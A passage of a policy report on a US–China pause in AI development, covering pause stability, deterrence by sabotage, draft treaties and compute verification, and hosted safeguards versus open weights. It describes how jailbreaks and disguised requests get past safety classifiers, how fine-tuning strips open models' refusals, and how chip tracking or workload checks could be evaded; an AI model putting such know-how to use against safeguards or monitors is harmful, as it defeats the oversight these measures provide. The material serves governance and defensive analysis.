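For a pause to hold, the honest country must also be willing to restart development if its rival cheats. In the payoff table it is, because racing yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.6. But if a race were so dangerous that the honest country would rather let its rival win than join in, the rival could cheat openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

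This happens when Gan replaces the risks in the payoff table with those from the pessimistic simulation. For the first 6.1 months, a race is too dangerous for the leader to restart. By then, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat of restarting it credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. Something else would have to deter cheating during the first six months. If the danger is much lower, with a 28% risk of catastrophe in a race, the threat is credible at once but cooperation is worth less. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then holds only until month 0.1.

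A mutual pause of this kind is therefore most likely to work when both governments think a race is dangerous but survivable. People campaigning for a pause often emphasize how likely extinction is. If they convinced only one government of this, that government might become less willing to threaten the response that would deter the other from cheating.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, which could end a pause that both countries were keeping. A government might also keep its spies' findings secret to protect the spies, which might leave the rest of the world unsure who had broken the agreement.

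### What inspectors might learn

Gan treats monitoring as an expense for each country. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the budget for inspections negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They think the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors might learn. A visit to check that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also show inspectors how to attack the base.

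The model has one country that might arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring has to be intrusive enough to make secret arming not worthwhile. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring country would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether the other country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

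They test this against three periods. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, which rivals could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also limited weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. The arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries, so the problem is common, though it may not explain every failure.

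AI looks like a difficult case. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a restricted activity resembles a permitted one and takes place next to other secrets. A data centre can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same chips, and it may also hold commercial secrets or intelligence work. For these reasons, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The trade-off may also be worse for China, because a government that keeps more secrets has more to fear from inspectors.

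Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading countries and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might make an arms race less dangerous, but it would not support a pause, because civilian research can produce the same dangerous capabilities.

The trade-off also matters for Gan's price of 27, which determines most of the dates. At that price, even the minimum monitoring takes more than half of each country's gain from a pause. If the alternative to a pause were a serious risk of catastrophe, inspectors' salaries and equipment would probably cost less than that. If the price were a tenth as high, the critical window would be about three weeks, and the growth in chips would hardly matter during a three-year pause. But if the price includes exposing military and commercial secrets, it could be more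 than double Gan's figure, and the pause could never begin.

Better inspection methods could therefore help most by revealing less about the country being inspected. Two Cold War agreements offer some encouragement. Washington and Moscow agreed to inspections in the INF Treaty, which banned their medium-range missiles, after they came to see the security risk of being inspected as mild. Coe and Vaynman also cite SALT I, an earlier nuclear arms agreement, which became possible as each country grew more confident that it could monitor the other from outside.

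### Enforcing a pause by threatening sabotage

In Gan's game, the honest country can answer a breach only by restarting its own research. In reality, it might instead try to destroy the cheat's programme. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that rival powers would sabotage the AI projects of any country that seemed about to build superintelligence alone. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could range from damaging a training run with malicious code to bombing data centres.

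Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence through sabotage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that frontier projects are easy to sabotage because they need huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, and because most companies have weak security. Unlike nuclear deterrence, this approach doesn't depend on retaliation. A country would disrupt a rival's project before it succeeded, and the risk of disruption could deter rivals even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

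By Gan's formula, a reliable threat of sabotage would make the pause hold until roughly month 30 instead of month 18.9. If sabotage left a country caught cheating with nothing, instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race, the temptation would fall from 0.383 to about 0.247 and the critical window from 6.89 months to 4.4. This assumes that the honest country would carry out the threat, that the sabotage would work, and that it wouldn't lead to war.

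In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely these conditions are without an agreement. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show how quickly the probability falls when an outcome depends on several uncertain steps.

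Timing is a problem for sabotage, as it is for restarting. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a key assumption that rivals can watch for some level of progress and stop a project when it gets there. David Abecassis, who wrote it, has argued that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that countries could agree on earlier warning signs if they had better information.

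They are less worried than their critics about the lack of precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. But Delaney points out that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack. A signed pause would help by giving both countries a written rule and making a breach easier to recognize.

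Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. This objection is strong when there is no agreement, but weaker during a mutual pause, because a country that cheats then risks losing the benefits of its rival's restraint.

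The danger of war is harder to dismiss. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a country to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing towards superintelligence creates this danger, whether or not anyone has a policy of sabotage. That reply is fair if countries would attack anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage its rival may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is uncertain.

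Much also depends on whether superintelligence would let one country dominate another. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the belief that it would among the main steps of the argument. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival. If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, even if they are wrong.

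Other proposals would make attacks less attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI and the systems around it more resilient, so that attacks would achieve less and losing a race would be less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances that neither country will try to dominate the other.

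These approaches conflict with MAIM over security. A threat of sabotage works only while AI projects stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests to people who favour MAIM that projects forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, partly so that rivals can see into one another's projects. But a weakness that lets China disable an American model might also let China copy it, which is the theft Paul Christiano fears.

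Inspections could reduce this conflict by letting countries protect their weights while showing that they weren't advancing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to push rivals towards accepting inspections. Delaney thinks MAIM's stability depends on verification, because a country that can't tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to break out first.

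## What draft treaties require and what inspectors could check

Inspectors' chances of catching a secret programme depend on what a treaty lets them see. Two proposals are detailed enough to examine. MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would stop AI development well short of superintelligence until the danger had passed, perhaps for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would let AI reach the level of the best human experts, hold it there for about five years and then let it advance further.

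### The superintelligence treaty

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The main limit for a new model is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have already exceeded this limit with models such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as many. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

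| What the draft limits | The rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Keeps new models below the scale MIRI considers dangerous |
| Further training of an older model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Prevents large improvements to models that already exist, including those with open weights |
| Smaller training runs | Need approval above 10²² FLOP | Shows inspectors how quickly methods are improving |
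| Chips outside declared sites | No cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Makes illegal training very slow |
| Research | No work on better general-purpose training or better AI chips | Stops the same compute from producing ever stronger models |
| Chip production | Only in monitored factories, with a possible cap on annual output | Keeps a country from stocking up and then leaving |

The limit on unmonitored chips makes the ban on large training runs much harder to break than the approval rule for smaller ones. The largest cluster that can legally go unmonitored is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI estimates that this cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the threshold for approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban.

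Both limits would fail without the restrictions on research, because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a legal cluster could train it in a week. The draft therefore bans research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient or spreads it across unmonitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

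Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice. Broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new processors and memory from the factory to the data centre.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An Executive Council of the two countries, acting only by consensus, would approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious places. Read literally, these rules would let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow such a veto, though no country has ever used its challenge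 procedure.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, countries that stayed out would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, while members could buy chips and use them under supervision. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The draft needs these powers because an agreement between only the United States and China would probably let the next-closest developer catch up within a couple of years.

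Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a country. MIRI suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing reach a deal in 2029 and let AI advance under limits until 2035, when they pause it at the level of human geniuses and concentrate on alignment research. They resume development in 2040 and go on to build superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers" and that avoiding AI's risks is necessary to enjoy its benefits.

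*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor, proposes sending new chips only to data centres that both countries audit, and placing auditors at chip companies and factories. The plan calls these data centres "whitesites" and aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Developers would also share much of their research so that neither country could keep a breakthrough secret.

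Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia. If one country abandoned the deal, the other could reach and disable much of its newest compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that putting valuable sites where they are deliberately vulnerable could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. He also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree so readily to host them. The first objection resembles the case against deterrence by sabotage, and it is strongest if the monitoring produces false alarms.

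Plan A lets the world's compute keep growing but severely limits progress in algorithms. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team explains that a covert project can pick up other people's algorithms but not their chips, so it falls further behind as the legal projects add chips. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra compute "dry tinder", because a government that left the deal could turn all of it to AI research at once. Gan's model supports Davidson's concern, since growing stocks of chips shorten the response window in that model. The cap on chip production that MIRI raises as a possibility would slow that growth.

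The AI Futures Project rejects a permanent pause, partly because the risk from covert projects grows the longer a pause lasts, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*. The plan assumes that it would take about ten years for someone to build enough untrackable compute. If that period begins with the deal in 2029, it ends around the time of the restart.

A critical review, also titled *AI 2040*, argues that the two governments would mostly be agreeing to transparency, and that bargaining power would determine what they banned. If so, Plan A would be easier to sign than MIRI's treaty but would leave the hardest negotiations for later.

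### What would end the limits

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty would want to know how it could leave. Finke examined eight international agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none defines when it would have succeeded and no longer be needed. Most only contain terms for a dissatisfied country to withdraw. Finke then graded several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI.

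| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to confirm | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

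A fixed date for lifting the limits is easy to confirm, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race again. An absence of incidents is also fairly easy to confirm, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a quiet period under the limits wouldn't prove that it was safe to lift them. Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment, is the condition most closely related to the danger. However, experts don't agree on how much preparedness would be enough.

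Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country that wanted to resume development could therefore end the agreement by rejecting every condition and refusing the extension. MIRI's treaty instead favours keeping the limits, because it has no end date and either superpower could veto higher ones.

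Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. Withdrawal clauses have caused trouble before. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't accept that it has left. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

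Five years is also much longer than the roughly 19 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. To last five years, an agreement would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in chips.

### Keeping count of chips

Inspectors would start with hardware, which the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as easier to monitor than data or algorithms. They could compare factories' output with what data centres report, visit declared sites, check serial numbers against the register and install cameras to make sure no hardware leaves. None of this requires new technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but it requires access to the buildings.

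Chips that reported their own locations would reduce the need for visits. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly how far it was from each server. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could send false answers from somewhere else. Engineers still need to make chips secure enough to resist tampering by a government that controls the building where they are kept.

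The chip count is most likely to miss chips hidden before it began. Smugglers have already moved many chips beyond official records, and a government could undermine its own count. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence.

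Even a tiny share could be a lot of compute by then. The median estimate for the project is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, more than Huawei's output for 2026. At the speed MIRI assumes, a stock of that size could in principle perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes. The estimate does not account for the chance that someone later discovers the project, but it shows why tracking nearly all chips may not be enough to enforce a low cap on training.

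### Finding data centres

MIRI's researchers think sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is far below what a satellite could reliably identify. To enforce it within their own countries, governments would have to use sales records, police investigations and tips from employees.

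Searching for data centres works well against a company hiding chips from its government, but much less well if the government is helping. A government could also divide a project among several sites, because developers are getting better at training one model across distant data centres. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips first and using the search as a second check.

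Military and intelligence sites are harder to inspect because inspectors may be unable to enter them even when they know exactly where they are. MIRI would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. That might make the treaty acceptable to both armed forces, but the most closely guarded buildings would receive the least direct inspection.

### Checking what a cluster is running

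Once inspectors find a cluster, they need to know whether it is training a new model or only running an existing one (inference). The same chips can do both. Power use and heat give some clues, but an owner who knows what inspectors are measuring could try to make one workload look like the other.

Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips is more promising. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would need more than a day to send one full set of updates, and ordinary training exchanges such updates constantly. The same connection could easily carry the text of users' questions and the model's answers. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, and engineers could build the system with minor changes to existing equipment. The main weakness of this approach is that new training methods may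 need much less communication, though nobody knows how well they would work for frontier models.

Inspectors could check what a cluster has been doing by re-running some of its work. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a way to do this without handing over secrets. Devices attached to the network record what goes in and out of the chips. The owner keeps the records, and the rival country receives only short digital fingerprints that make later alterations detectable. Inspectors then choose records at random, and the owner enters them into a sealed computing facility. The facility repeats the work and reveals only whether it followed the rules.

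Inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of the work. If they re-ran one job in every thousand and always recognised an illegal one, a cheat who ran 1,000 illegal jobs would have a 37% chance of escaping detection. With 5,000 illegal jobs, that chance would fall below 1%. This assumes that the devices record everything. Guards and cameras would have to stop anyone from bypassing them, and the system could not detect work on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

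A faulty chip or a software error could cause the same mismatch as cheating, so some alarms would be false. But if inspectors accepted every excuse, a country could cheat with less risk of being caught. Cankaya proposes extensive testing beforehand and an agreed series of increasingly detailed investigations, but asks other experts how to make this acceptable to both countries.

Inspectors may now need to do more than tell training from inference. When MIRI's researchers wrote their draft in 2025, they thought existing models weren't capable enough to advance AI research substantially. AI now does a growing share of that research, so inspectors would also have to check what people were asking permitted models to do. AI companies already use classifiers to find forbidden requests on their own services. It would be much harder for a company to prove to a foreign inspector that its classifier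 had seen every request and that users hadn't disguised any.

### Detecting forbidden research

Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to monitor because much of it needs few chips. Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would allow anyone to keep 16 H100s without monitoring.

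Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need bigger tests. Inspectors could review the code for every large training run on declared chips and ask where any new method came from. A covert team might then discover a better algorithm but be unable to use it on a large declared cluster without revealing it. This check would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre.

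Inspectors could also monitor the people who can advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are probably tens of thousands of them, and lists 28 ways of checking on them and their organisations or limiting what they can do. Governments could interview researchers, reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. An American programme for reporting financial crimes pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, a related version of MIRI's, would place auditors inside organisations whose legal work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978.

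Making the research illegal would discourage most people even if inspectors couldn't catch everyone. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving in compute that now takes about four years would take about 42 years. Progress might slow less than that, because the most determined researchers could be among the most talented.

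As long as research needs scarce human experts, inspectors can look for people who disappear from public life or change jobs without explanation. But AI systems could replace these experts. A covert project that used AI researchers would need only the model and enough chips to run it, and would have fewer employees who might report it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research restrictions too.

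A government could also use employee monitoring, searches and reviews before publication to suppress legitimate research or harass political opponents. Protected channels for whistleblowers carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

### Why missiles were easier to count

Nuclear inspectors usually checked large objects with few civilian uses. Under the INF Treaty, they could monitor the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. They weighed vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and sometimes X-rayed them, but didn't need to know what was happening inside the factory. An inspector at the gate of a data centre can learn how many chips it contains, but its owner can switch those chips to a different task within seconds.

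The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a problem more like the one AI inspectors would face, because nuclear material can fuel power plants as well as bombs. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its work shows that inspectors can monitor a large civilian industry for many years. But its inspectors can weigh and measure nuclear material, which AI inspectors could not do with an algorithm that fits in a file or in someone's memory.

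*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, governments could make the problems of monitoring large-scale AI development as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have handled. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly when the politics allowed. This conclusion covers development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so it is less reassuring about small research projects.

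Negotiators have sometimes excluded activities they could not check. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs but not small-scale research. This would be easier to verify than a limit on both, but the cap would become less effective each year as algorithms improved.

### What could start now

The two countries could begin some checks as soon as they agreed to give each other access, while others need years of engineering.

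| What inspectors check | Could start now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registers, counts, cameras and factory monitoring | Chips that report their location and resist tampering by a government |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power and sales records, visits | A reliable way to find small clusters |
| Workloads | Inspectors on site, or chips switched off | Automatic checks that protect secrets |
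| Research | Interviews, whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering | Trustworthy automated reviews of code and model use |

Estimates of how long the missing technology would take to develop vary with how much security it must provide. MIRI's draft cites two to five years for chips that could resist a capable government trying to cheat without getting caught. MIRI's researchers hope that engineers could add monitoring devices to existing chips in one to two years, provided inspectors already know where the chips are. The AI Futures Project also expects verification to need one to two years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives "a few years" with serious effort for a system that would require special hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both countries had verified.

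Until verification technology is ready, giving inspectors physical access can often take its place. MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Governments that signed early would therefore have to choose between admitting more foreign inspectors and losing the use of some chips. Both options make an agreement less attractive, especially to a government that fears what inspectors might learn.

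In an interview, Kokotajlo argued that engineers should start building verification devices now, along with kits that restrict existing chips to inference (summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He proposed that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. American companies could test the equipment under domestic rules before China agreed to anything, though China would still need to make sure the devices could not be used to steal secrets.

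Verification work is not keeping up with these plans. Friedman points out that Plan A requires owners to declare and refit about 99% of the world's compute, while the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track. In spring 2026, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* found growing interest but far too little development. Delay also makes verification harder. MIRI's researchers warn that as models become more capable, checking that people use them only for permitted purposes will become more expensive and might become impossible.

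## How hosted safeguards limit misuse, and what releasing weights changes

A misuse agreement is worth having only if hosted safeguards stop most dangerous requests and downloading a model's weights lets people do harm they couldn't do through a hosted service.

### What happens to a dangerous request

When someone asks a hosted model how to purify a restricted chemical for a weapon, the company may already know something about them, because it can require a payment card or, for sensitive uses, proof of who the customer is and where they work. These checks tie a series of requests to one account, though a determined criminal can get round them. They also let a company give trusted people more freedom. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that some companies give special access to researchers who study how to defend against hackers, but that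 academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

An input classifier then screens the request. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, because developers train it to decline such questions. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the reply as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence. Afterwards, the company can log the exchange, look for accounts that keep triggering the classifiers, and suspend them.

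*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains and tests its classifiers. Training starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sets out permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each topic. Software translates and rewords these examples, and disguises some of them with known tricks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject in many forms. Without examples of permitted topics, the classifier would block too many ordinary questions about chemistry.

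The output classifier is trained to predict, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the prediction passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

### How well classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers against *jailbreaks*, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards. The model refused 14% of these requests without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers also blocked about one in 260 ordinary requests that the service would otherwise have answered, and they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

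Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly every dangerous question in a subject. Universal jailbreaks are the main worry because a novice who wanted to build a weapon would need many detailed answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had gotten answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused far more harmless requests than later ones, so the result doesn't show that a version customers would tolerate is equally hard to break.

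*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer system, which Anthropic built after testers found ways past the old one. The old system checked requests and replies with separate classifiers. The new one checks each reply together with the request that produced it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise.

Checking everything in this way was expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues added a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes. On one of Google's open models, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two results:

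final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination catches more than either part alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Compute added (old system = 100) | Serious flaws found per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
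| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious flaw here if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the old system raised the cost of running a model by roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest one raises it by less than 1%. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a company to run a hosted model without classifiers.

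The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one serious flaw in roughly 198,000 attempts. With only one flaw found, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the old system's rate. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version that uses both a small and a larger classifier, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

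An attacker who gets past a classifier may also end up with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions in two ways that had worked against the old classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions correctly, but scored 32% with one disguise and 49% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

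Account checks and logs help a company limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each disguised request has a 5% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the company suspends the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to 23%. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so suspension helps less than this suggests.

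However, a company can't suspend everyone who triggers a classifier. The newest system would refuse 500 of every million requests. If ten of the million were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be false alarms. Most of these would probably affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rate for biologists could therefore be much higher than the one in 2,000 across all customers.

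### What changes when the weights are public

Someone who downloads the weights gets the main model but none of the service around it.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The company chooses its customers | Anyone with a copy can use the model |
| Classifiers and probes | They screen every exchange | They run only if the user wants them |
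| The model's own refusals | They work as a further barrier | They remain at first, but more training can remove them |
| Logs and suspension | The company can notice a pattern and end access | Nobody else sees the requests |
| Repairs | The company can fix a flaw for everyone at once | Old copies keep the flaw |

The only safeguard in the table that comes with the weights is the model's own training to refuse. The 14% that Sharma and colleagues measured suggests that this training is weak by itself against someone who knows how to disguise a request. They tested a hosted model whose refusals were intact, and an open model may have weaker refusals to begin with. When American and British government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, NIST reported that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to exploit software flaws or attack networks.

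People without the resources of a large laboratory can remove an open model's refusals. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that researchers with little compute and varying expertise have improved open models and directed them towards harm in biology and hacking. Once one person has posted an altered copy, others can download it without repeating the work.

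The largest open models are still hard to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 38 H100s. Those chips would cost more than $1 million at the price MIRI used for its draft treaty. A small criminal group would more likely rent the chips, use a smaller model or pay a company that hosts a copy. That company could monitor its users and run its own classifiers, but a customer who disliked this could look for another host.

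Release is also irreversible, because a developer can't delete copies on private machines. National restrictions on a website may not help much. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western site for open models, yet Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies made 41% of the models people download from it.

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when a capability will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. If hosted models become able to find a certain kind of software flaw and open models take four to seven months to match them, companies can use those months to find and repair such flaws in their own software. A developer that publishes weights sooner shortens that period for everyone.

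### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers could avoid part of this problem by releasing models that never learned the dangerous material, because a user who switches off a classifier doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea for biological threats. The researchers filtered text on the subject out of the training data, trained new models on the rest, and then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on dangerous text. The filtered models resisted this for much longer than models that received their safeguards after the main training, and they did about as well on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool.

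Filtering therefore protects best against people who need the model because they can't find or understand the information themselves. An expert with the right documents could supply what the model lacks. Even so, a safeguard that makes an attacker gather specialist material and retrain a model is much stronger than one the attacker can leave out.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. Moonshot then counted how many tasks several models could solve on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

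| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reduced the new model's improvement over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57 points to 47.5. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's model, which was slightly better at hacking, was also available to download.

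The timing of the cuts may explain part of this result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. Removing material from the added training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were never trained on the text that was filtered out.

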